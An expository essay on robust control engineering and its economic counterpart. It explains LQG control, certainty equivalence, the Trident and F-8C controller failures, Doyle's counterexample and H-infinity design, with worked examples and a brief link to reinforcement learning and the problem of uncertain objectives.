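# Robust control and model uncertainty: why engineers and economists formalised doubt about the model before doubt about the objective

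## What a control problem takes as known

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that designs controllers to keep working when the engineer's model of the system is wrong. Engineers developed it from the mid-1970s, and its best-known form is H-infinity control. Around 2000 two American economists, Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, brought it into macroeconomics to study households and central banks that distrust their own models of the economy. Both fields worked out an exact mathematics for doubt about how the world responds to one's actions, but they treat the objective as fixed. People who build AI systems often worry that the objective itself is wrong, and the older fields offer much less help with that. The reasons begin with what an ordinary control problem takes as given.

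### The parts of the problem

A ship's autopilot has one job, to hold a heading. Elmer Sperry designed one around 1910, using a gyroscope. Bechhoefer, in *Control Theory for Physicists*, places it in the years when engineers were slowly learning to separate three devices that older machines had combined: a sensor to measure, a controller to work out a response, and an actuator to carry it out. On the ship, these are the compass, the autopilot itself and the motor that turns the rudder.

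Engineers call the system being controlled the *plant*. Here it is the ship, but the term is broader. *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem* (Athans, 1972), a control engineer's tutorial for economists, applies it to a national economy. There, the controller sets government spending, and unemployment and interest rates are among the variables that respond.

The *control*, usually written u, is what the controller can set directly, which for the ship is the rudder angle. A *disturbance* is anything that affects the plant without being chosen, such as wind and swell. The *state*, written x, is the list of numbers that, together with the future controls and disturbances, determines the plant's future behaviour. For the ship, heading and rate of turn are roughly enough. Heading alone is not, because a ship that is already swinging keeps swinging for a while even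 with the rudder centred.

The *model* is the designer's equation for how the state changes. For a ship, it predicts where the bow will point in ten seconds from the current heading, rate of turn and rudder angle. The plant, which is the ship itself, may behave differently. The designer may have measured the rudder's effect on a half-laden ship in deep water, and the owner may then sail her empty up an estuary. Engineers call the single model they work from the *nominal model*. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, call it the *approximating model*, which is a better name because it makes clear that the model is not exact.

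The last thing a control problem takes as known is the *objective*, a function that scores every possible voyage. For the autopilot, it might add up the squared heading error over time, plus some weight times the squared rudder angle, since working the rudder hard uses fuel and wears the gear. Bechhoefer remarks that control theorists want to make a system "better" and that the word already implies a human element. Nothing in the ship's physics makes one heading better than another, so somebody has to supply the preference. Some control problems need very little such input. Sutton, Barto and Williams, in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, distinguish regulation and tracking, where the aim is to follow a reference path, from optimal control, where the aim is to maximise or minimise some function of the system's behaviour, with or without a reference path. The autopilot's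 heading is a reference, but trading heading error against rudder wear makes steering an optimal control problem.

*Feedback* ties the parts together. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the opening chapter summary on the companion site to a control textbook, defines it as two or more dynamical systems connected so that each influences the other. The rudder turns the ship, the compass registers the turn, and the autopilot moves the rudder again. A helmsman who worked out the whole sequence of rudder angles in port and then played it back at sea would be running "open loop", and any gust or error in the model would carry the ship off course. With the loop closed, the controller corrects the deviation whatever caused it. Feedback is therefore a defence against a wrong model, which Athans gives as one of the main reasons for using it. But a loop that reacts too strongly or too late can make the plant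 oscillate or run away, even if it might not have done so by itself.

### The same parts in a Markov decision process

Researchers in artificial intelligence describe the same situation in different terms. A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for taking a given action in a given state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. This requirement is why the ship's state had to include its rate of turn. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state, and the problem is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

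| Control engineering | On the ship | Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The ship in the water | Environment |
| State | Heading and rate of turn | State |
| Control | Rudder angle | Action |
| Model, with the odds of each disturbance | Equation of motion, with the odds of each gust | Transition probabilities |
| Objective, usually a cost to minimise | Heading error plus weighted rudder effort | Reward, to maximise |
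| Controller | Autopilot | Policy |

Little except a minus sign changes in translation between control and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves its policy by trial and reward. MathWorks, which sells software for both fields, tells users that a reinforcement learning policy behaves much like the controller in a control system. The cover design of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is based on the paths of a simulated bicycle controlled by such a program.

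Two differences matter. The basic Markov decision process assumes that the decision maker sees the state exactly, whereas a ship has only a compass of limited accuracy. It also combines the model and the disturbances in its transition probabilities. This is compact, but it makes it easy to confuse not knowing which next state will occur with not knowing the probabilities.

### The linear-quadratic problem and its solution

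The standard theory of the 1960s restricts the model to straight-line relationships and the objective to squares. In its simplest form the plant follows

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + ξ(t),

where x(t) now lists how far each state variable is from where it should be, u(t) is the control, and ξ(t) is a random disturbance that averages zero. The matrices A and B are the model: A gives the plant's motion when left alone and B the effect of the control. The designer wants the u that minimises the expected value of

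Σ [ x(t)′ Q x(t) + u(t)′ R u(t) ],

a sum of squared deviations and squared control efforts over time. The matrices Q and R are the weights, and they are the objective. The designer picks them.

If the controller can see x exactly, the best rule is u(t) = −G x(t), which makes each control a weighted sum of the current deviations. On a ship, for example, the rudder angle is a fixed number of degrees for each degree off course, plus a fixed number for each degree per second of swing. The Riccati equation, a recursion that runs backwards from the final moment, gives the gain matrix G. It uses A, B, Q and R, but not the size of the random disturbance.

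Real sensors are noisy and usually miss part of the state, so the designer adds a Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. At each step the filter uses the model to predict the next state, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and shifts the estimate part of the way towards the measurement. The shift is larger when the sensor is more accurate or the estimate less certain. The result, x̂(t), is the best estimate of the state given everything measured so far.

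With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the complete solution is u(t) = −G x̂(t), which engineers call LQG control, for linear, quadratic, Gaussian. The designer computes the gain G as if there were no noise and the state estimate x̂ as if there were no control problem. Combining the two is optimal, though not obviously so. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, credit the first version of the proof to Joseph and Tou in 1961. They also describe how quickly engineers adopted the theory, above all in the Apollo programme. Part of the appeal was that nearly all the arithmetic could be done on the ground beforehand, which suited the limited hardware on board.

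### Why the noise drops out

Economists reached a version of the result before engineers did. Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957 showed that, with a linear model and a quadratic objective, a planner can replace every uncertain future quantity with its best forecast and act as if the forecast were certain. Athans treats this property, called *certainty equivalence*, as essentially the same as the engineers' separation of control from estimation.

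A problem with one decision and no time in it is enough to show the mechanism. An action u produces b times u. The aim is to produce 1. Effort has weight r, so the loss is

(bu − 1)² + r u².

The number b is the model, and the target 1 and the weight r make up the objective. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to u to zero gives the best action, u = b / (b² + r). With b = 1 and r = 0.25, the best u is 0.8 and the total loss is 0.2, of which 0.04 is for missing the target and 0.16 is for effort. The decision maker stops short of the target because getting closer would add more loss from effort than it would remove from the miss.

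Now let a random shock ε, with average zero and variance σ², disturb the output. The miss becomes bu + ε − 1, and its square is (bu − 1)² + 2(bu − 1)ε + ε². The middle term averages zero and the last averages σ², so the expected loss is the old loss plus σ². Because σ² does not depend on u, the shock raises the expected loss without changing the best u. With a variance of 0.1, the expected loss rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the best choice is still 0.8.

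The same holds over many periods. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online economics lecture, takes a one-variable problem with fixed weights and raises the standard deviation of the shocks from 0 to 3. The best control stays at about −0.52 times the current state, while the expected cost due to the shocks rises in proportion to their variance. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999) gives a similar result for a central bank. In its model, next period's inflation is a times today's inflation, minus b times the interest rate, plus a shock. The best interest rate is a/b times today's inflation (measured from the target), however large the shocks are.

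All of this requires the shock to be *additive*, meaning that it is added to the output and its size does not depend on the decision maker's action. If b is uncertain, the argument fails, because b multiplies u and the spread of possible outcomes then grows with the action.

### Three places for doubt

The designer of a control system may be unsure about the disturbances, the model or the objective. A designer who is unsure about the disturbances knows their probabilities but not which will occur, such as whether the next gust will come from port or starboard. One who is unsure about the model doesn't know exactly how the plant responds. An autopilot's maker, for example, may not know how the ship responds to the helm when empty. A designer who is unsure about the objective doesn't know which function to optimise. The ship's owner might accept a less steady course to save fuel, or might care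 about the arrival time and not the heading.

In the one-step example these are doubt about ε, about b, and about r or the target. Suppose the designer chooses u = 0.8. If b is 0.5, the action yields 0.4 and the loss is 0.52 instead of 0.2. If b is 1 as assumed but the weight on effort, r, should be 1, the best action is u = 0.5, with a loss of 0.5, while u = 0.8 gives a loss of 0.68. The designer has to supply both b and r, but only an error in b shows up in measurements when the plant moves. Athans mentions that engineers judge how far off a model is by testing whether a Kalman filter's prediction errors look like pure noise.

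LQG control handles only doubt about the disturbances. The designer specifies A, B, Q, R and the noise statistics as known quantities. Hansen and Sargent make the same point about the economists' version, in which Simon's and Theil's decision maker knows the model completely, except for the next draw of a Gaussian shock.

Practitioners knew that their models were wrong, and they accounted for the error by treating it as noise. Athans recommends overstating the random disturbance as a "flag" that the equations are in error, so that the filter relies more on measurements and less on the model. Designers used this method successfully to track re-entry vehicles, after a great deal of trial and error in simulation. But noise represents model error poorly, because the theory assumes that the noise at each moment is independent of both past noise and the control. If a ship responds to its helm twice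 as strongly as the designer thinks, the error is proportional to the rudder angle and behaves the same way every time. Athans himself says that modelling errors are certainly not white noise, which has no pattern over time.

He also explains why feedback does not always make up for errors in the model. The control can correct a drift in the *state*, but it cannot change a *parameter* of the plant that differs from its value in the model. If that difference may be large, he warns, the method may not give a satisfactory design. Åström's lecture slides on the history of control, *The Second Wave*, give the eventual conclusion that feedback from the full state is robust but feedback from measured outputs is not.

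### Averaging and worst-case design

A decision maker who admits doubt about b has two main ways to act on it. One is *averaging*, or assigning probabilities to the possible values and choosing the action with the best expected result. If b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the best action falls from 0.8 to 0.67.

*Worst-case design* means specifying a set of possible values, without probabilities, and choosing the action that gives the best result if the most harmful value in the set is true. With the same two values, the best action rises to 1, where the loss is 0.5 whichever value is true.

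So the same doubt makes one decision maker more cautious and the other bolder. This split also appears in monetary policy. The Bank of England paper traces the cautious answer to William Brainard, who averaged over an uncertain b in 1967. It also reports that Sargent's worst-case rule for a model of an open economy can move interest rates more sharply than the ordinary optimal rule. In the paper's own one-equation model of inflation, though, the two rules are the same.

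## Optimal controllers that failed on slightly wrong models

LQG control treats one model as exact, rather than averaging over possible models or preparing for the worst of them. This was acceptable for Apollo, because its engineers knew the mechanics of a spacecraft very well. In the early 1970s other engineers tried the theory on vehicles that move through water and air, where the numbers in A and B are known much less accurately, and the results disappointed them.

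### The Trident and F-8C studies

Systems Control Inc. designed an LQG controller for the US Navy's Trident missile submarine, with Michael Athans, a leading advocate of the method, as consultant. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, their introduction to a journal issue on stability margins, report that the controller unexpectedly made the submarine surface in simulations of moderately rough seas.

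The study was classified, so the public evidence consists of recollections, which differ. Athans's final report on 18 years of funded research, *The Remarkable Story of NASA Grant NGL-22-009-124* (1984), dates the work to 1973 and mentions an oscillation but no surfacing. In his account, large disturbances drove one of the control surfaces, the movable fins that steer the boat, to the end of its travel, and the submarine oscillated while the fin stayed there. The submarine may have both oscillated and surfaced.

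Athans attributed the failure to fins reaching their limits. In a linear model, doubling the commanded angle always doubles the force. If a fin stops at 20 degrees while the controller commands 40, the control has half the effect that the model predicts, and B is wrong by a factor of two for as long as that lasts. Athans saw that nobody knew how much loss of control effect an optimal controller could tolerate when it moved several fins at once.

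NASA used the F-8C Crusader, a jet fighter, to test digital flight control. Its dynamics change so much with speed and altitude that one linear model cannot cover them, so in 1975 Athans, Greene and colleagues designed a separate LQG controller for each flight condition on a list. They chose the objective carefully, setting the weights with NASA's help so that the controller would move the elevator at its full rate to remove an acceleration of 6 g, and revising the weights for sideways motion several times. They also warned that the controller for one flight condition might make the aircraft unstable in another. Their program ran several Kalman filters side by side, used the prediction errors to compute the probability that each model was the true one, and averaged the controllers' commands, weighted by those probabilities.

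The team called the overall performance in early simulations very good. Two years later, *The stochastic control of the F-8C aircraft* (Athans, Castanon and colleagues, 1977) reported theoretical weaknesses and a "need for using common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify designs that came from pure theory. Safonov and Fan quote this verdict and call it a euphemism. *An Analysis of the Multiple Model Adaptive Control Algorithm* (Greene, 1978), a doctoral thesis by a member of the team, reports that the real aircraft matched none of the models in the bank, and that the computed probabilities often swung rapidly between two of them. The team added filters to slow the swings. Athans wrote that the algorithm "defied understanding" even after two doctoral theses on it.

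The F-8C case is weaker evidence against LQG than Safonov and Fan suggest, because the part that went wrong was a scheme for blending LQG controllers. Honeywell's rival design, the only one that was later flight-tested successfully, also derived its control laws from a quadratic objective. It estimated the aircraft's main parameters during flight and computed the gains from those estimates (Stein, Hartmann and Hendrick, 1977). So the quadratic objective does not explain the difference between the two designs.

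### Gain margin and phase margin

Engineers who designed single loops by classical methods routinely calculated how wrong a model could be before the loop became unstable, and expressed the answer as two numbers.

The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which the strength of a feedback loop can be multiplied without making the loop unstable. The loop's strength doubles if a ship responds to its rudder twice as strongly as the model predicts, and falls if a fin is stuck at the end of its travel.

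The *phase margin* is the extra lag the loop can take before it becomes unstable, written as an angle, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. If a ship's bow takes a minute to swing from one side to the other and back, a correction that arrives 10 seconds late is 60 degrees late. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the bow further in the direction it is already moving.

LQG theory did not use either number. Rosenbrock and McMorran (1971), in *Good, bad, or optimal?*, argued that quadratic-optimal control of an industrial plant was usually infeasible and could have serious defects where it was feasible. They warned that the loop gains of a real plant may all change at once, in any combination, and that an optimal design might then lack an adequate margin. Athans himself wrote in 1971 that the most pressing need in the field concerned "modeling inaccuracy". These warnings had little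 effect. By 1975, according to Safonov and Fan, most doctoral students in control no longer studied the classical methods.

### What full measurement guarantees

After the Trident study, P. K. Wong, a student of Athans at MIT, proved in a 1975 master's thesis that a linear-quadratic controller that measures the full state keeps the system stable if the gain in any control channel falls by up to half or rises without limit, even if all the channels change at once. In *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (1977), Safonov and Athans showed that the controller also tolerates a phase shift of up to 60 degrees in each channel. Both results assume that the objective penalises each control separately, so that the control-weighting matrix R is diagonal.

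For a single control, both numbers follow from an inequality that Kalman had proved in the early 1960s, and Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, trace the robustness of these controllers back to it. Send an oscillation of frequency ω once round the loop and write what comes back as a complex number L(ω), whose size is the amplification and whose angle is the shift in phase. Because the feedback is corrective, the loop subtracts what comes back. At L = −1 the oscillation therefore reproduces itself exactly, and the loop is on the edge of instability. Kalman showed that optimal full-state control satisfies

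|1 + L(ω)| ≥ 1

at every frequency, which keeps L at least a distance of 1 away from −1.

Multiplying the gain by m brings the loop to the edge of stability only if mL = −1, that is, if L = −1/m. The inequality rules out every value of L between −2 and 0, so this can happen only if −1/m is −2 or lower, which requires m to be one half or less. The loop therefore stays stable for any m above one half, however large.

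To find the phase margin, take a frequency at which L has size 1. The points 0, −1 and L form a triangle with two sides of length 1 and a third side of at least 1, so the angle at 0 is at least 60 degrees. An extra lag of less than 60 degrees therefore cannot rotate L to −1.

### Doyle's counterexample

In full LQG control, a Kalman filter's estimate replaces the measured state. The lecture slides *LQG Robustness* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2008) note that the resulting loop is guaranteed to be stable, but this guarantee applies only when the plant matches the model. In 1978 John Doyle, then a consultant to Honeywell and a graduate student at Berkeley, showed that LQG has no guaranteed stability margin when the plant differs from the model.

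Doyle's plant has two states, and its equations give their rates of change:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

The same random disturbance w, of intensity σ, acts on both states. The controller receives only y, which is x₁ plus sensor noise v of intensity 1. Without control, x₂ grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, and x₁ grows with it. The objective is to minimise the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

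The LQG control is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The Kalman filter corrects both estimates by d times its prediction error, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Suppose the control acts on the real plant with m times its modelled strength, so that mu replaces u in the second equation. The controller stays as it was, and its filter still assumes m = 1. Deviations die out only if every coefficient in the loop's characteristic polynomial, whose roots are the growth rates of the deviations, is positive. Two of the coefficients depend on m, and they give the conditions

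d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

The two conditions require m to lie between 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) and 1 + 1/(df).

With q = σ = 60, both square roots are 8, so f and d are both 10 and df is 100. The cap is 1.01, so the loop becomes unstable if the plant responds just over 1 per cent more strongly than its model. The floor is 0.92, but a full stability test, which also looks at how the coefficients combine, raises it to 0.93. The table gives the exact limits for three settings and, for comparison, the limit when the controller measures both states.

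| q = σ | f = d | LQG: gain can rise by | LQG: gain can fall by | Both states measured: gain can fall by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 4 | 6.25% | 7.6% | 50% |
| 60 | 10 | 1% | 7.0% | 80% |
| 9,600 | 100 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 98% |

With both states measured, the gain can also rise without limit, as Wong proved.

At q = σ = 60, the upward margin is so thin because a constant control almost sustains itself around the loop even at m = 1. If the plant is at rest under a constant control u, then y = mu. If the controller receives a constant y, it settles on a control of df/(df + 1) times y, which here is 100/101 of y. A constant control therefore returns around the loop multiplied by m × 100/101. At m = 1.01 this factor is 1, so the plant can stay off target indefinitely. Above that the offset grows, and at m = 1.02 it doubles about every 16 units of time.

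Designers often raised q and σ because they believed this made a design less sensitive to error. Raising σ is the same technique as the "flag" of extra noise that Athans had recommended to economists. In Doyle's example it reduces the margin, and even the smallest values of q and σ leave a margin of only about 6 per cent.

The effect of the extra noise depends greatly on where it enters. Suppose the designer builds the filter as if the disturbance struck only x₂, the state on which the control acts, and were far larger than it really is. With q = 1 and σ at a million, the loop then tolerates any gain from about half its nominal value to six times that value. Gunter Stein of Honeywell led the work that turned this technique into a design method called LQG/LTR, where LTR stands for "loop transfer recovery". To get this margin, the designer must accept a filter that is no longer optimal for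 the real noise.

The counterexample shows that optimality guarantees no margin, so a designer has to check each case. It does not show that LQG designs are usually fragile, and many are not. *Robust and optimal control* (Doyle, 1996) also criticised the full-state guarantees that LQG's defenders had cited, calling them "of no practical value". Doyle's own plant suggests why. With both states measured and q = 60, the loop stays stable under a hundredfold increase in gain, but a delay of 0.14 units of time destabilises it. At q = 1,000, a delay of 0.045 is enough. The phase margin is above 60 degrees in both cases, but the loop oscillates faster at the higher q, so the same angle corresponds to a shorter delay.

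### Where the fault lay

When m is exactly 1 in Doyle's plant, no controller has a lower expected cost than the LQG solution. When m is 1.02, the same controller lets the deviations and the cost grow without bound. Evaluating the objective on the real plant would therefore reveal the failure. The error was in the model's value for m, the strength of the control, which the designer had taken as exact.

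An error in the model is easy to notice. The Trident's designers saw the boat surface in simulation and knew, without checking their weights, that it should not have. Such an error is usually easy to trace too, because an engineer can change one number in the simulated plant, run the same controller again and see whether the trouble returns. The F-8C's trouble was harder to trace because the blending of controllers hid the cause, but there too the investigators looked for it in the mismatch between the aircraft and its models. A wrong weight in Q or R causes no such obvious failure, because the loop stays stable and efficiently does something slightly different from what the owner wanted.

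Engineers therefore set out to repair the model. The main result was H-infinity control, which replaces the single plant with a set of plants. Economists later noticed the same failures.

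## H-infinity control: one controller for a whole set of plants

An engineer who distrusts a model has to specify how wrong it might be before mathematics can help. In H-infinity control, the designer bounds the model's possible error separately for each frequency, then looks for a single fixed controller that works on every plant within those bounds.

### Putting a size on the error

Engineers write the true plant as

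(1 + WΔ) P.

P is the nominal model. At each frequency ω it is a complex number, like the loop response L(ω). The designer sets the weight W to the largest relative error expected at each frequency. Δ is any stable system that amplifies no oscillation, so its size is at most 1. Nobody knows which Δ is the true one, so the controller has to work for all of them. If W is 0.2 at some frequency, the real response there may be up to 20 per cent stronger or weaker than the model's, or lead or lag it by up to about 12 degrees.

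Suppose a ship's steering gear responds up to one second late and the model ignores the delay. If the bow swings back and forth once a minute, a one-second delay causes 6 degrees of lag and a relative error of about 10 per cent. For a six-second swing, the lag is 60 degrees and the error is 100 per cent. For a two-second swing, the rudder pushes exactly the wrong way and the error is 200 per cent. W must therefore climb steeply with frequency to cover even this small physical omission.

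Most models lose accuracy at higher frequencies. Seiler (2019), in the lecture slides *Robust Control*, shows this by comparing measured responses of a voice coil motor with the simplified model that designers use. He also notes that individual units differ. To choose W, an engineer can repeat such measurements, divide each by the model's response, and draw a simple curve above the largest deviation from 1 at each frequency.

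### The small-gain condition

The mathematics came from a theory with a different purpose. In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, Zames (1966) looked for conditions under which a feedback loop keeps its signals bounded, without first assuming its parts were linear. One result was the small-gain theorem. If two stable systems form a loop and the product of their largest amplifications is below 1, the loop is stable, because every signal shrinks on each trip round the loop. Safonov and Fan quote Zames's hope of drawing useful conclusions "from only coarse information about a system", and add that in 1975 control theorists still regarded the theorem as an "exotic plaything".

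Its use in robust control needs two more quantities. With L as the response once round the loop,

S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L).

S, the *sensitivity*, is the factor by which the loop multiplies the effect of a disturbance on the output. An S of 0.1 removes nine tenths of that effect. T, the *complementary sensitivity*, is the factor by which the loop passes a reference signal and sensor noise through to the output. S and T always add up to 1.

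A loop is on the edge of instability when 1 + L = 0. On the true plant L becomes (1 + WΔ)L, and

1 + (1 + WΔ)L = (1 + L)(1 + WΔT).

The controller stabilises the model, so 1 + L is not zero. The second factor can be zero only if WΔT equals −1, and since Δ has size at most 1, this requires WT to have a size of at least 1. So the loop is stable on every plant in the set if

|W(ω) T(ω)| < 1 at every frequency.

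The two systems in the small-gain theorem are here Δ and the rest of the loop, which multiplies the signal from Δ by −WT before returning it. The argument also assumes that the true plant has as many unstable modes as the model.

For this set, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If |WT| reaches 1 at some frequency, some admissible Δ has the phase needed to make the product −1. Doyle describes this as the step that robust control added to the 1960s theory, which had offered only sufficient conditions.

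The condition reproduces the margins of the older designs. For the LQG controller that failed when the plant responded 1 per cent too strongly, L at zero frequency is −100/101, so T is −100 and the condition requires W to be below 0.01 there. A controller with full measurement keeps |1 + L| at 1 or more, so |S| is at most 1 and |T| at most 2. It therefore tolerates any error that stays below 50 per cent at every frequency.

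### Choosing a controller by its worst frequency

The condition tests a controller that already exists. In *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981), Zames posed sensitivity reduction as an optimisation problem and separated it from the problem of stabilising the loop. The designer puts a weight V on S, large at the frequencies where disturbances matter most, and looks for the controller that minimises the peak of |VS|.

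The peak of a system's response over all frequencies is its *H-infinity norm*. The H refers to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who studied the functions involved, and "infinity" indicates a maximum. A system with norm γ puts out at most γ² times the energy it receives, where energy is the squared signal added up over time. LQG control instead minimises an average over all frequencies, so a narrow, high peak may add little to that average.

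Zames also showed that uncertainty about the plant limits how much feedback can reduce disturbances. At a frequency where W is 2, the stability condition requires |T| to be below one half. Because S + T = 1, |S| must then be above one half, so feedback removes less than half of any disturbance there.

A designer usually wants good performance on every plant in the set, as well as stability. On the true plant the sensitivity is S/(1 + WΔT), which in the worst case has size |S|/(1 − |WT|). Keeping V times this below 1 requires

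|VS| + |WT| < 1 at every frequency.

Since S and T add up to 1, no controller can meet this condition at a frequency where V and W are both 1 or more. Designers therefore ask for small S at low frequencies, where the model is good, and small T at high frequencies, where it is poor. A ship's autopilot, for example, can correct a slow drift off course but should not move the rudder in response to short waves.

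The norm is an odd way to describe wind and sea, because a disturbance with all its energy at the ship's most sensitive frequency is much rarer than the kind LQG assumes, which is spread over many frequencies. Doyle says that robust stability was the main reason for developing the H-infinity methods and that the worst-case disturbance mattered less. "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything," he writes. So engineers changed their objective to fit their description of model error, not because they doubted what the ship's owner wanted.

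### The 1989 solution, read as a game

Doyle recalls that a 1984 procedure mathematically solved the general problem of finding the best controller, but it required several Riccati equations of increasing size and produced very complicated controllers. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis, 1989) reduced the work to two Riccati equations, as in LQG control, and gave a controller with no more states than the plant.

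The equations also describe a game. One player chooses the control u to keep a cost low. An opponent chooses the disturbance w to drive the cost up, but incurs a penalty of γ² for each unit of energy in w. If the plant starts at rest and the controller can always keep the cost from exceeding the total penalty, the norm is at most γ. A lower γ reduces the penalty and makes the controller's task harder. Safonov and Fan trace the idea to work on games by Medanic in 1967 and by Mageirou and Ho in 1977, before anyone in control engineering spoke of H-infinity.

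A plant with one state shows how it works. The state follows

dx/dt = x + u + w,

so a deviation grows if nobody corrects it, and the cost is the sum over time of x² + u². With γ² as the opponent's price, the players compete over the total of

x² + u² − γ²w².

Suppose the total from state x onwards is Xx², for some number X. When both play their best, the running score and the change in Xx² must cancel at each moment:

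x² + u² − γ²w² + 2Xx(x + u + w) = 0.

The u that minimises the left-hand side is −Xx, and the w that maximises it is Xx/γ². Putting both in and dividing by x² gives the Riccati equation

1 + 2X − (1 − 1/γ²)X² = 0.

If γ is infinite, the penalty on disturbances is infinite and the equation gives the ordinary optimal gain, X = 1 + √2, or 2.41. At γ² = 2 it gives X = 2 + √6, or 4.45. At γ = 1 the squared term vanishes and X is −1/2, which is impossible because the controller's cost cannot be negative. Below γ = 1 the equation has no positive solution either.

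No gain k works at γ = 1, because the opponent can defeat any of them with a constant push w. Under the control −kx, this push moves the state to w/(k − 1) and holds it there, so the cost per unit of time is (1 + k²)/(k − 1)² times w². This ratio falls towards 1 as k rises but never reaches it, so the cost always exceeds w², the opponent's penalty per unit of time at γ = 1.

| Price γ² | Gain | Average cost under random noise | Largest amplification of energy | Smallest destabilising error |
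|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (ordinary control) | 2.41 | 2.41 | 3.41 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 4.45 | 3.01 | 1.75 | 0.76 |
| 1.1 | 22.5 | 11.8 | 1.10 | 0.95 |

In the last column, the growth rate and the strength of the control, both 1 in the model, can be wrong at the same time. The column gives the distance from the model to the nearest plant on the edge of instability, measured as the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. With the ordinary gain, that plant grows at a rate of 1.21 and responds to the control at half strength.

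Moving from the ordinary gain to the gain for γ² = 2 raises the average cost under random noise by 25 per cent and the smallest destabilising error by 40 per cent. Lowering γ² from 2 to 1.1 nearly quadruples the average cost but raises the smallest destabilising error by only another quarter. The lowest possible γ is therefore rarely a sensible choice.

The game also shows why defending against a disturbance protects against a wrong model. At γ² = 2 the opponent's best disturbance is 2.22 times x. Adding this to the plant is equivalent to raising its growth rate from 1 to 3.22, and no measurement of x could distinguish the two. So the opponent is in effect choosing a harmful plant, within a budget. But it can choose only w, and the objective x² + u², on which both players are scored, is fixed before the game starts.

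If the controller sees x only through a noisy sensor, it needs a second Riccati equation for the estimate. For the plant above, with sensor noise weighted equally with w, the second equation has the same solution as the first. The whole problem then has a solution only if the product of the two Riccati solutions is below γ². This raises the lower limit on γ from 1 to 1 + √3, or 2.73, so the guaranteed limit on energy amplification rises from 1 to about 7.5.

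H-infinity control also changes the state estimate. A Kalman filter gives the same estimate whatever the objective is, but Doyle and colleagues show that the H-infinity estimate depends on the objective, because the objective determines which disturbance is worst. An error in the objective's weights would therefore distort the controller's state estimate as well as its actions.

In general, no formula gives the smallest workable γ, so engineers guess a value, check whether the equations have acceptable solutions, and adjust it. As γ grows without limit, the controller approaches the LQG controller. The same equations solve a problem without an opponent, in which the designer trusts the model but is averse to risk.

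### Errors in several known places

A real plant may be uncertain in several places. On a ship, both the rudder's effect and the compass reading may be wrong. The designer can collect all the errors into one block Δ and apply the small-gain test to it, but the test then also covers errors that cannot happen.

Suppose a signal grows tenfold on its way from the rudder error to the compass error and shrinks tenfold on its way back. The two factors cancel over a round trip, so no signal can sustain itself as long as each error has a size below 1. The small-gain test uses the largest amplification, 10, so it guarantees stability only for errors below 0.1. It treats the two errors as a single block, which could contain a direct link from the compass's input to the rudder's output. Such a link would let a signal skip the shrinking half of the trip, but the ship doesn't have one.

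The *structured singular value*, written μ, takes account of where the errors are. At each frequency, 1/μ is the size of the smallest error of the allowed pattern that brings the loop to the edge of instability. The loop is stable for all allowed errors of size at most 1 when μ stays below 1 at every frequency. In the example, μ is 1, while the small-gain test gives 10. Safonov introduced the reciprocal of μ in 1980 under the name "excess stability margin", and Doyle named μ in 1982. Doyle, Wall and Stein also pointed out that one can treat a performance requirement as an additional, fictitious error.

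To calculate μ, engineers change the units of the signals between the error blocks, which changes the amplifications but not the plant. If the signal at the compass is measured in units ten times as large, both amplifications in the example become 1, and the small-gain test gives the right answer. The lowest result over all such changes of units is an upper bound on μ. Safonov and Fan report that Doyle proved this bound is exact for up to three errors when the errors may have any phase, and that finding the best units is a convex problem, which computers solve reliably.

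With more errors the bound may be too high, and exact computation is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm always finishes in reasonable time as the number of errors grows. Software therefore calculates an upper bound that guarantees stability up to a certain size of error, and searches separately for a specific error that destabilises the loop. If the two results are close, the engineer knows the margin almost exactly. Designing a controller to minimise μ is harder still. The usual procedure alternates between improving the controller and improving the units, and may stop short of the best design.

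Some errors are plain numbers, such as an uncertain mass, and cannot shift the phase. Doyle (1985), in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, considered this case too. Vladimir Kharitonov had found an exact test for one version of it in 1978. If each coefficient of a loop's characteristic polynomial lies in a known interval, and the coefficients vary independently, the whole family is stable exactly when four particular polynomials are. Fradkov and Polyak (2020), in *Adaptive and Robust Control in the USSR*, recall that the result raised great hopes, which were disappointed because it did not extend to matrices with uncertain entries or to discrete-time systems. In most plants the coefficients also do not vary independently, because one physical quantity affects several of them.

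### Where the method reaches its limits

The guarantee covers every plant in the set, including plants that could not exist. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes on uncertainty describe the methods as conservative to the extent that the set includes such plants. If a rudder's strength may be anything from half to one and a half times its nominal value, then W is 0.5, and the set also contains plants that lag the model by 30 degrees, so the controller has to allow for that lag even if the rudder never lags.

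The one-state plant gives a measure of the loss. With the ordinary gain of 2.41, the largest value of |T| is 1.71, so the test guarantees stability for any error in the control's strength below 59 per cent, that is, for strengths from 0.41 to 1.59. The loop is actually stable for every strength above 0.41, so the lower limit is exact and the upper one comes only from the symmetry of the set.

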